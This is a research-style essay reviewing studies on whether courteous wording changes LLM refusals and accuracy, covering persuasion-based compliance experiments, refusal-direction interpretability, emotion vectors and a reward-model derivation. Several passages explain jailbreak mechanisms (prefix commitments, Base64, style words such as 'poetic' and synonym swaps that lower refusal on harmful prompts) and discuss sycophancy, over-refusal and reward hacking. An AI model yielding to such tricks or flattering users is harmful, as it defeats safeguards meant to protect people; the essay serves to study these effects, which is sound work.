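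The follow-up's liking prompt comes closer to gratitude. In the example that Meincke and colleagues give, the user says they really appreciate how clearly the model explains procedures of this kind. In the control, the user says they are writing because the model has discussed such procedures before. This may be the closest thing to a proper test of appreciative wording, because it has a matched control, recent models and requests that developers want refused. But the user also praises the model's skill, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point increase came from thanks and how much from praise. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and in one case it described the user as trying "to butter me up". An ordinary "thank you" seems less likely to prompt such a comment, though it may also have less effect.

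Authority and commitment had much larger effects in the 2025 study, and both change more than tone. An expert's endorsement adds information about who supports the request. Commitment adds an earlier exchange, so GPT-4o mini has already called the user a "bozo" when the user asks it to call them a "jerk".

Commitment also matters when a user thanks a model for an earlier answer, because that answer may itself raise or lower compliance, and it is hard to predict which. All three newer models complied more often after answering an easier request of the same kind, but Jordan's nine models complied less often after a harmless question on the same topic. The results may differ because giving a mild insult sets a precedent for giving a harsher one, while answering a harmless question sets no precedent for answering a harmful one.

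### Polite phrases in the control prompts

The control prompts from 2025 provide unintended evidence about courtesy. All seven controls for lidocaine asked for the same information, but compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for the liking control, in which the user remarks on how impressive humans are, asks for a favour, and mentions having a chemistry question. The researchers meant the wording of these controls to be neutral, yet it changed compliance more than six of the seven persuasion principles did.

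Four of the seven controls include a polite lead-in, either "Can you do me a favor?" or "I wonder if you could help me with a task". Average compliance was higher in those four than in the other three for lidocaine (66% versus 2%), but lower for the insult (14% versus 47%).

Neither gap is a fair measure of courtesy, because the controls differ in many other ways: some mention science, some give the model permission to be rude, and two begin with an earlier exchange. The social proof control, which gets 90% compliance on its own, also greatly raises the insult average for the other three. Still, a researcher who tested only lidocaine could have concluded that asking for a favour is an excellent jailbreak, and one who tested only the insult could have concluded the opposite. That is a good reason to distrust any result based on one polite sentence and one request, including the *Call Me A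 Jerk* results for individual principles. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell to 28 points, and commitment remained the most reliable principle throughout.

### Politeness and exam questions

The best-known study of politeness in ordinary tasks is *Should We Respect LLMs?*, in which Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked the wordings to check the levels. For each language, the researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and one model specialised in that language on 5,200 to 5,700 exam questions.

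These models are now outdated, but two of the levels are nearly a minimal pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in the feature under test. Level 4 is a plain order, and level 5 is nearly the same order with "please" or its equivalent. The table shows how many points each model's score changed relative to the plain order. It also includes the most polite level, which turns the order into a question, and the rudest, which in English calls the model a "scum bag" and adds a vague threat.

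| Language and model | "Please" | Most polite | Rudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.2 | +2.2 | −5.9 |
| English, GPT-4 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| English, Llama 2 70B | −0.9 | +3.4 | −23.3 |
| Chinese, GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.1 | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| Chinese, GPT-4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Chinese, ChatGLM3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Japanese, GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.6 | −0.6 | −5.7 |
| Japanese, GPT-4 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −2.4 |
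| Japanese, Swallow 70B | +1.2 | +0.8 | −4.1 |

"Please" made essentially no difference to accuracy. It raised five scores and lowered four, never by much more than a point. (The maximum Chinese score was well below 100, so the Chinese differences look smaller than they were.) The most polite wording had larger effects in both directions. Rudeness lowered eight of the nine scores. In Vinay and colleagues' disinformation experiment, too, rude wording had more effect than polite wording.

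Yin and colleagues also found that polite prompts tended to produce longer summaries. GPT-4's English summaries averaged 68 words at the most polite level and 59 with the plain order. But the researchers softened the length limit along with the tone. The plain order was not to write more than two or three sentences, while the polite prompt said only that the model didn't need to write more than that. The extra words may therefore have nothing to do with politeness.

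A much smaller experiment, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), suggested the opposite. It tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, with ten runs per tone. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones. The difference between the two extremes is equivalent to two questions out of 50. The differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared ten runs on the same questions. They therefore show that GPT-4o's scores differed fairly consistently on those 50 questions, but provide little evidence about whether they would differ on another 50.

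The result did not last. In a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) retested GPT-4o in February 2026 on 50 questions, apparently the same ones. Very polite prompts now scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, while neutral prompts scored lowest at 80.4%. They then tested four models on 570 questions from a standard exam benchmark, adding flattering and threatening prompts. The average scores for some of the tones were as follows.

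| Model | Neutral | Polite | Very polite | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 81.1% | 80.3% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Polite prompts scored within about two points of neutral ones on every model, slightly higher on the two Gemini models and slightly lower on the two OpenAI models. Flattering prompts lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by more than 10 points, although they also contained polite requests. Praise and courtesy had very different effects on at least this model, which is another reason not to treat the Wharton liking result as evidence about "please". GPT-4o showed no such difference, and *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) also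 reports nearly equal GPT-4o scores for flattering and very polite prompts, at 88.6% and 88.5%.

However, the neutral condition was flawed because its prompts already contained a "please". Dobariya and Kumar began every prompt for the 50 questions, even the very rude ones, with a fixed instruction that included "Please answer this multiple-choice question". The polite condition therefore tested the effect of adding more courtesy.

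Other studies of ordinary tasks have similarly mixed results. According to Dobariya and Kumar, a separate 2025 report from the Wharton group, *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that politeness sometimes helped performance and sometimes lowered it. They also report that *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts generally did worse than neutral or very friendly ones on GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, with significant differences only in some humanities subjects, and that tone hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, rated 22,500 responses in three languages on qualities such as clarity and depth, and concluded that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model.

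### Adding "Thank you"

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* comes closest to testing the effect of thanks alone. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave four models 11,000 questions from eleven tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They added "Thank you." after the instructions and set the temperature to 0. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.0% on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, from 65.0% to 64.4% on Llama 2 70B and from 57.7% to 56.5% on Llama 2 13B. It rose from 41.8% to 43.1% on Llama 2 7B.

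These averages hide many changes to individual answers. Adding a single space to the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Adding "thank you" changed the pattern of right and wrong answers more distinctively than adding a greeting or a space, which surprised the researchers. A user could find plenty of questions that ChatGPT got right only after a "thank you", and about as many that it got right only without one, so the phrase can affect individual answers without much effect on average accuracy.

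If a single space in a prompt can change hundreds of answers, a few refusals that turn into compliance after "thank you" is added don't show that gratitude caused the change.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to refusals

Exam questions give a model little reason to refuse, so accuracy on them mostly measures how well it answers, while a refusal test measures whether it answers at all. Wording could easily affect one of these without affecting the other.

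Even if politeness has a negligible effect on accuracy, it may have a large one on compliance. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo's exam scores rose by 0.2 points with "please" and 2.2 points with the most polite wording. In Vinay and colleagues' experiment, the polite prompt raised the model's compliance with requests for disinformation by 17 points. These sizes aren't directly comparable, because the prompts and perhaps the model versions were different. Results for persuasion were similar in GPT-4o. Flattery changed its exam score by half a point, while the seven persuasion principles together raised its compliance by 10 points where there was room for change.

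Refusals can also lower accuracy. Yin and colleagues counted an exam answer as correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in the response, so a refusal would normally count as wrong. Refusals may therefore explain part of Llama 2 70B's 23-point drop when the prompt was insulting. The base version, which had no instruction tuning or preference training, lost only about one point.

The researchers did look at refusals in another task, which asked models to label sentences containing stereotypes as positive, neutral or negative. They describe the refusals without giving counts. Under the rudest English prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo often refused to label the sentences and Llama 2 70B also tended to refuse, but GPT-4 rarely did. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused even the rudest prompts. This is some evidence that hostile wording can cause over-refusal in older models, though the rudest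 English prompt contained a threat as well as an insult. It doesn't show that models refuse polite requests less often than plain orders.

Salinas and Morstatter found a more extreme case when they added well-known jailbreak texts to their harmless questions. Two of the texts cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 78.6% to 6.3% and 4.1%, mainly because it answered about 90% of the questions with a stock refusal. A study of politeness that reports only accuracy could miss a similar change in refusals, or mistake it for a change in ability.

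## How could a courteous phrase change whether a model refuses?

Polite wording raised compliance in some experiments, but the researchers did not test why. A model might treat courtesy as a sign that the user means no harm. It might imitate human conversations, in which people usually grant polite requests. The added words might also shift the model's internal activations towards compliance, or any extra text might do this by making the alarming part a smaller share of the prompt. These explanations can overlap, and preference training could be behind several of them, but they lead to different predictions about which requests, models and phrases should show the effect.

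### Courtesy as a sign of harmless intent

Developers train some models to judge what a user intends, and courtesy could be weak evidence about that. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 10% of borderline requests are harmful, and that users word 30% of the harmless requests and 20% of the harmful ones politely. Out of 1,000 requests, 290 are then polite: 270 of the 900 harmless ones and 20 of the 100 harmful ones. The chance that a polite request is harmful is

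$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{polite}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.02}{0.29} \approx 6.9\%$$

The other 710 requests are plain, and 80 of them (11.3%) are harmful. A model that refused every request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful would therefore answer the polite requests and refuse the plain ones. That would be a reasonable use of the evidence as long as the numbers stayed the same.

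But attackers can easily change the numbers. If they all say "please", 370 of the 1,000 requests are polite and 100 of those are harmful, so knowing that a request is polite now raises its chance of being harmful to 27%.

| Share of harmful requests that are polite | Chance of harm if polite | Chance of harm if plain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 27.0% | 0% |

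A model trained on the old pattern would go on answering polite requests after courtesy had become a warning sign.

This explanation predicts that courtesy matters mostly for ambiguous requests. If 90% of the requests of some kind are harmful, a polite one still has an 86% chance of being harmful under the original proportions, and a cautious model would refuse it. The explanation also predicts that direct evidence about intent, such as a stated purpose, has a larger effect than "please".

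Whether a courteous phrase makes refusal more or less likely would depend on the training data, and some evidence suggests that models pick up incidental cues from it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, the model also learns to associate the harmless parts of those prompts, which they call refusal triggers, with refusing. One of their examples is a request that opens with "Can you help me" and asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Training on it could link refusal to making videos, and even to asking for help.

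To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training prompts while keeping everything else. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 modified to rarely refuse, training it on the original harmful prompts paired with refusals and ordinary examples paired with helpful answers. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts. After training with a fifth of the weight on the harmful examples, it refused 71.4% of them. When GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned-up prompts to be much less like the originals, the rate dropped to 45.4%.

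Some of this may be indiscriminate refusal, since the same model also refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after training with ordinary examples. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 harmless ones modelled on the triggers, refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%. The model apparently needed to see the same incidental wording in both harmful and harmless examples to learn that the wording didn't matter.

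The experiment by Xue and colleagues suggests that courtesy could strengthen refusals, although they did not test "Can you help me" by itself and so did not measure the effect of any courteous phrase. A polite request will look more like the harmful prompts in a developer's safety data if those mostly begin "Could you please", and more like the ordinary examples if the harmful prompts are mostly blunt orders. Since most developers don't publish their safety data, this explanation could be fitted after the fact to a commercial chat model that refuses polite requests more often or less often. A better test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same harmful requests, worded politely for one copy and bluntly for the other. If the explanation is right, the first copy should be more likely to refuse polite requests.

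### Imitation of human conversations

A chat model learns a great deal about conversation before any safety training. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a paper from Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can't specify how a model should behave in every situation. The model fills the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining. In human conversations, people who ask nicely tend to get what they ask for, so a model might continue a polite request with a helpful answer because that is the usual response.

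*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) applies Brown and Levinson's politeness theory to a conversation with an early Microsoft chatbot. It explains that the "preferred" response to a question is an answer. Someone who doesn't want to answer can stay polite by explaining why. A courteous question therefore puts some social pressure on a person to answer, and a model trained on human text could reproduce the effect of that pressure without feeling it.

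Courtesy may also affect which part of the training data the model draws on. According to the blog post *Please and thank you* (2026), Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to *Scientific American* that polite prompts may steer a model towards "more courteous, and therefore probably more credible, corners of the Internet." This is a guess about the quality of answers, though, and more credible sources would not obviously contain help with something harmful.

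People also refuse polite requests when the request is bad enough. Someone who politely asks a pharmacist for drugs without a prescription will probably get a polite refusal with a reason. If models imitate people, we therefore have clearer reason to expect courtesy to change how a model refuses than how often it refuses. It might apologise more, explain more or offer an alternative. If the judge counts some of those softer responses as compliance, courtesy will seem to have weakened refusals more than it did.

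If imitation is the cause, phrases that people consider more polite should also have a larger effect. "Could you please write it?" should work better than "Please write it", which human raters scored as less polite than average. Questions should have some effect even without courteous words, because they call for an answer. Klerings and colleagues found more compliance with questions than with orders, which fits the imitation account but can't confirm it, because a question may also sound less like a demand for usable instructions.

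Another prediction is that pretrained models should respond to tone before any instruction tuning. The little evidence available points the other way. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, insults sharply lowered the exam scores of the chat version of Llama 2 70B but barely affected the base version. This suggests that later training created most of the sensitivity to rudeness, or at least made it visible, though exam scores are a poor guide to refusals.

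### A shift along a refusal direction

A chat model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers, and researchers can add that pattern while the model runs. Moving the activations along a refusal direction makes refusal more or less likely. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction mediates refusal, and later papers that describe several directions or conditional ones.

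Wording can affect a model's behavior only through its activations, so if courtesy has any effect, this explanation is true in a weak sense. It competes with the other explanations only if the words themselves cause the shift in activations, regardless of what they suggest about the user or how a person would react to them. In that case, the effect of a phrase should depend on the size of the shift it causes rather than on how polite people find it, and cancelling the shift should remove the effect.

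Zhang and colleagues tested this idea for single words, though not for courtesy, in eight open models. Five were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the others were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. The researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair matched a harm word with a neutral twin of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the activations just before the response began. The difference between the two versions is

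$$D_{pw} = h^{H}_{pw} - h^{N}_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here h denotes the activations for prompt p and word pair w, with either the harm word (H) or its neutral twin (N) added. The shift μ is common to all prompts and words, while A_p is specific to the prompt, B_w to the word pair, and I_pw to the combination. Both versions contain an extra word, so the subtraction removes the effect of adding one. In Qwen3.5-4B, which the researchers used to develop the method, the common shift accounted for 30% of the total squared difference and the individual words for 15%. Different harm words therefore pushed the model largely the same way, and Zhang and colleagues used μ as their direction.

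They next checked whether the direction causes refusals or only accompanies them. Adding one unrelated harm word to the end of a prompt raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points across the eight models. Subtracting 1.5 times the average shift from the activations lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, and adding the same amount on prompts without a harm word raised it by 4 to 39 points. Half that amount had smaller effects of the same kind, while equally large shifts in random directions changed refusal by at most 2 points. This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal in these models.

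But this direction has a much larger effect on over-refusals than on refusals that a developer would want to keep. Zhang and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-4B away from refusal by three times the average shift. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful fell by 21.5 points, from 88.6%, while its rate on harmful prompts fell by only 4.1 points, from 98.6%. If courtesy works through this direction, it may mostly reduce mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

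#### "Poetic" worked and "professional" did not

The researchers also used the direction to score words. They added each of 71,583 words to prompts that Qwen3.5-4B wrongly refused, and measured how far each word moved the activations along the direction. In a second scan, which used ordinary harmless prompts, the words that moved the activations furthest away from refusal mostly named a style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical".

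Zhang and colleagues added ten of these words, one at a time, to 96 harmful prompts. The words lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by an average of 18.6 percentage points compared with neutral words of the same length. The drop ranged from 8 points for "creatively" to 36 for "poetic". On 96 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, the average drop was 30 points.

The researchers had also chosen 24 words by hand that they expected to lower refusal, in six classes that included professional, educational and fictional words. None of the classes reliably lowered it. Fictional words produced the largest drop, 2.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and words about containment raised refusal by 7.5 points.

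Professional words had no detectable effect, which weakens the claim that courtesy works as evidence of harmless intent, since a word that suggests a professional purpose should be better evidence than "please". But a single word added to the end of a prompt is a poor way to state a purpose. When Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases that suggest bad intent, such as "without getting caught" or "what steps", from harmless prompts, refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, although the fall was not statistically clear in Llama. Those deletions also changed what the prompts asked for.

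The word "poetic" also changes the request. Zhang and colleagues report that the model carried out requests in the style the added word named, so a harmful request may have produced something closer to a poem than to usable instructions. "Please" doesn't ask for a different kind of answer, so the large effect of "poetic" is weak evidence about how large an effect "please" might have.

The judge also counted a response as a refusal if the model said it couldn't or wouldn't help but then helped anyway. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from responses that no longer included that statement but were otherwise the same.

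#### Did the edited prompts keep their meaning?

Zhang and colleagues also replaced words in prompts instead of adding them. They found the word that contributed most to refusal and used a language model to generate synonyms not associated with harm. On harmful prompts, replacing one word lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points across the eight models.

Replacing an alarming word with a synonym can easily soften the request too, so the researchers had two other models judge whether each edit preserved the request. GPT-6 Luna was stricter than Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows the share of edits each judge accepted. It also shows the range of the drop in refusals across the eight models, first with all edits and then with only those both judges accepted.

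| Prompts and method of choosing the word | Fall in refusal, all edits | Accepted by GPT-6 Luna | Accepted by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Fall in refusal, edits both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, chosen by deleting each word in turn | 3–28 points | 61% | 79% | 2–16 points |
| Harmless, chosen from the word scores | 5–29 points | 33% | 53% | 5–20 points |
| Harmful, chosen by deleting each word in turn | 8–23 points | 58% | 71% | 1–10 points |

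According to the judges, many of the edits had changed the request. Excluding those edits shrinks the effect, especially on harmful prompts, but 19 of the 24 remaining estimates were still statistically distinguishable from zero. Wording seems to affect refusal apart from meaning, though by less than the first figures suggest. No people checked the edits, and the two judges disagreed about a fifth of them. GPT-4.1's polite rewrites in Panda and Rai's experiment may also have changed the requests, and there was no comparable check of each prompt.

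Zhang and colleagues do not report testing "please" or "thank you" separately. Their results show that a courteous phrase could change refusals by shifting activations, but not that any such phrase does. Their scan almost certainly included "please", because it covered the model's own vocabulary and the 50,000 most frequent English words. The researchers say they are releasing the scores, so looking up "please" would be an easy first step. That score would only be a prediction, and each model would need its own, because the rankings are only moderately similar across models.

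Even a good score on one direction could miss part of the effect. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifiers did well on familiar kinds of attack but often failed on new ones. Those that could capture more complicated patterns than a single direction worked better for changing the models' behaviour. So courtesy could affect refusals without moving the activations much along Zhang and colleagues' direction, which came from harm words.

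### Warmth and emotion concepts

More specifically, a warm message might make the model's response warmer, and a warmer response might be less likely to be a refusal. The Anthropic paper on emotion concepts provides evidence about parts of this chain. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across emotions to get a direction, or "emotion vector". They stress that these vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

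The first step looks plausible, since the emotional content of a prompt does carry through to the start of the response. In one test, a user described a marriage as going either well or badly, then asked the same question about an anniversary party. The "happy" vector was substantially more active just before the response when the marriage was going well. But the two descriptions gave the model different facts that called for different answers, and "thank you" adds no comparable information.

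Other results suggest that a user's warmth may not matter much. The "loving" vector became more active just before the response in all eight prompts designed to separate the user's emotion from the model's, including one in which the user complained that the previous answer had been useless. If the model prepares a caring response for everyone, a kind user can't add much.

Anthropic's training also seems to have weakened the model's response to heavy praise. When a user called the model wise and basically perfect, the vectors for happy, excited and jubilant were less active after post-training (the training that follows pretraining) than before it, and the model replied more bluntly. This result comes from one prompt, and extravagant praise is different from ordinary thanks. Still, the result fits Anthropic's aim of reducing sycophancy and suggests that a developer can train a model not to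 reward flattery.

There is better evidence for a link between warmth and yielding to the user. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards the happy, loving or calm vectors, it became more sycophantic, meaning it was more likely to go along with a user's implausible claim. Steering it the other way made it less sycophantic but harsher. The researchers also found the "angry" vector active in some refusals of harmful requests, and they cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which steering models along emotion directions changed how often they refused.

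These findings don't establish that courtesy weakens refusals. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether user warmth changes refusal. They changed the activations directly, which may have a much larger effect than anything a user can type. Agreeing with a false belief is different from helping with something harmful. The anger could also be a response to the harmful content without affecting whether the model refuses.

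*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions what the emotion vectors represent. It repeats the story-writing procedure and shows that averaging word vectors that don't vary with context reproduces much of the evidence that a model represents emotion concepts. The emotion vectors might therefore reflect emotional vocabulary instead. That objection doesn't affect the steering results, and it matters less for courtesy than for Anthropic's broader claims, because "thank you" is emotional vocabulary and a model that reacted only to such vocabulary could still react to it.

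### Dilution by any extra text

The simplest explanation is that a courteous phrase weakens a refusal only by making the request longer, so that the alarming words make up a smaller share of it. If so, neutral filler of the same length should work as well as "thank you in advance", longer additions should work better than shorter ones, and the effect should be smallest on prompts that are already long.

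Zhang and colleagues' word scan gives weak evidence of dilution. On prompts that Qwen3.5-4B wrongly refused, 70% of the 71,583 added words moved the activations away from refusal. The median shift was only 0.09 standard deviations. Replacing the most alarming word in similar prompts moved the same model's activations by 0.86 standard deviations and lowered refusal by 28 points. If the effect is proportional, a typical added word would lower refusal by about 3 points. This is a rough but reasonable guess at how much "please" could lower refusal on wrongly refused prompts if it acts like any other added word.

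On ordinary harmless prompts, the same kind of scan gave the opposite result: over 95% of the words moved the activations towards refusal, with a median shift of 0.13 standard deviations. Perhaps an irrelevant word makes any prompt a little less typical of its kind, so a suspicious prompt looks less suspicious and an innocent one looks slightly odd. Dilution would then be real, but its effect would depend on which kind of prompt the word was added to. It still couldn't explain the effect of "poetic", because Zhang and colleagues measured that against neutral words of equal length.

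Dilution also doesn't seem to work through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all chat models) combines information from different tokens. In Qwen3.5-4B, the harm word received no more attention at the end of the prompt than its neutral twin did, and direct attention to it accounted for only about 1% of the shift along the direction, so extra text that drew attention away from it would probably have little effect. In the informal experiment with nine opening sentences, every added sentence made OpenAI's open models comply less often, which is the opposite of the effect dilution would have.

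### The argument that polite words do nothing

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) argue from the mathematics of attention that politeness should have almost no effect. They study a single simplified attention head, the basic unit of a transformer, and ask when its output will tip from "good" to "bad" content (wrong, misleading, irrelevant or dangerous).

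Their model represents each token by a vector. The head combines the vectors of all the tokens so far into a weighted average, c, and outputs whichever token has the largest dot product with c. (The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles.) If G is the vector for good content and B the vector for bad content, the output tips when c·B overtakes c·G. In their formula, each prompt token with vector P contributes

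$$e^{P \cdot G}\,(P \cdot G - P \cdot B)$$

to the prompt's bias towards good content. Johnson and Huo reason that "please" and "thank you" have little to do with the topic, so their vectors should be nearly at right angles to both G and B. Both dot products are then about 0, and the contribution is 1 × (0 − 0) = 0. Polite words also take a share of the head's attention, but this shrinks c·G and c·B in the same proportion and so doesn't change which is larger. The argument therefore counts against dilution as well as against any special effect of courtesy.

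The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about right angles, which Johnson and Huo did not check in a trained model. That assumption is also less convincing for refusals than for facts. "Please" may be irrelevant to whether the Earth is flat, but a refusal often depends on the first few words of the response, such as "Sure" or "Sorry", which are not about the topic either. Polite words could easily be closer to one of these than to the other. Johnson and Huo also modelled when a response goes bad, often partway through, and did not include refusal as a separate outcome.

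A real chat model has many attention heads in many layers, with other components between them. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), which develops a similar tipping formula, partly accounts for this. In its simulations, a full transformer block moved the tipping point by only about one step. But the block's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately, had random weights, so it had learned nothing about politeness, harm or refusal.

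In the trained model that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, the MLPs, nearly all of them in the later layers, produced 73% of the shift that harm words caused along the refusal direction. How far a word's own vector pointed along that direction did not reliably predict its effect (the correlation was between −0.35 and 0.04). A word's vector can therefore be nearly at right angles to the refusal direction and the word can still change whether the model refuses, because later layers convert what the model has read into a shift along that direction. Johnson and Huo's argument is a good reason not to expect polite words to act directly on the output, but it doesn't rule out an effect that a model learned in training.

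## Is the effect a jailbreak, reward hacking, or neither?

If training has taught a chat model to answer polite requests that it would otherwise refuse, people might call the result a jailbreak or blame it on reward hacking. A jailbreak happens while someone is using the finished model, whereas reward hacking happens during training, when the model earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend. A polite request could therefore be a jailbreak that works because of past reward hacking, a jailbreak with some other cause, or neither.

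### When a polite request is a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines restricted behaviour as behaviour that developers train a model to avoid. It defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request for restricted behaviour by modifying the request. Getting a model to write a mild insult about a friend's singing doesn't count, since few developers train a model to avoid that. A polite request for help with a crime would count if the model refused the plain version and answered the polite one.

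An input can be a jailbreak even if the user isn't trying to get round a refusal, although the word "attempt" implies that intent and Xu and colleagues likewise describe a jailbreak as an adversarial procedure. Plenty of people say "please" to chat models out of habit. If one of them asks, out of curiosity, for something the model ought to refuse, and gets it only because of the courtesy, the safeguard has failed just as it would have for an attacker. The user's intent matters to a company deciding whether to suspend an account, but it doesn't affect how often the safeguard fails. Accidental jailbreaks would also be hard to notice, because the user never sends the same request without the courtesy for comparison.

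Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why jailbreaks work: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these objectives compete when a prompt sets them against each other. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase of enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come after such an opening. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the opening apparently had to commit the model to answering rather than just be friendly.

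Thanking a model in advance could create the same kind of conflict, since a refusal fits awkwardly after thanks for an answer. The pressure should be far weaker, though, because the model still chooses its own first words. "Please" doesn't presume an answer, so if competing objectives explain the effect of courtesy, "thank you in advance" should weaken refusals more than "please" does.

Mismatched generalisation happens when a model can understand a prompt that its safety training did not prepare it for. Wei and colleagues' main example is a request written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 learned to read Base64 in pretraining but had probably never been trained on a refusal of a Base64 request. Mismatched generalisation is unlikely to explain an effect of ordinary courtesy, because people write politely so often that most safety datasets must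 contain some polite requests. It is a more plausible explanation for an effect of very elaborate courtesy, such as the 34-word template in Panda and Rai's experiment.

### How a small reward margin becomes a courtesy effect

Reward hacking requires a closer look at preference training. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. Developers usually fit the reward model to pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a person preferred one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

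$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%.

Developers then train the chat model, π, to earn a high score without moving too far from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model as it was after instruction tuning. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

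KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the chat model's response probabilities differ from the reference model's. The number β sets the price of that difference, so a small β lets the reward change the model more. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

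Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the trained model's probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the model has only two possible responses to x, a compliant answer C and a refusal R. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of compliance:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(C\mid x)}{\pi^*(R\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,C)-r(x,R)}{\beta}$$

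The difference r(x, C) − r(x, R) is the reward margin of complying over refusing. Now let x′ be a polite version of x, and suppose that courtesy raises this margin by δ but leaves the reference model's odds alone. When we subtract the equation for x from the one for x′, everything cancels except the extra margin:

$$\text{rise in the log-odds of compliance} = \frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the log-odds of compliance rise by δ/β = 0.5, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. For a model that complies with 5% of plain requests, the odds rise from 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, to about 0.087. The compliance rate is then 0.087/1.087, or 8.0%. The same δ has a different effect if the starting rate is different or β is smaller.

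| Compliance with the plain request | Polite request, β = 0.1 | Polite request, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 62.2% | 73.1% |

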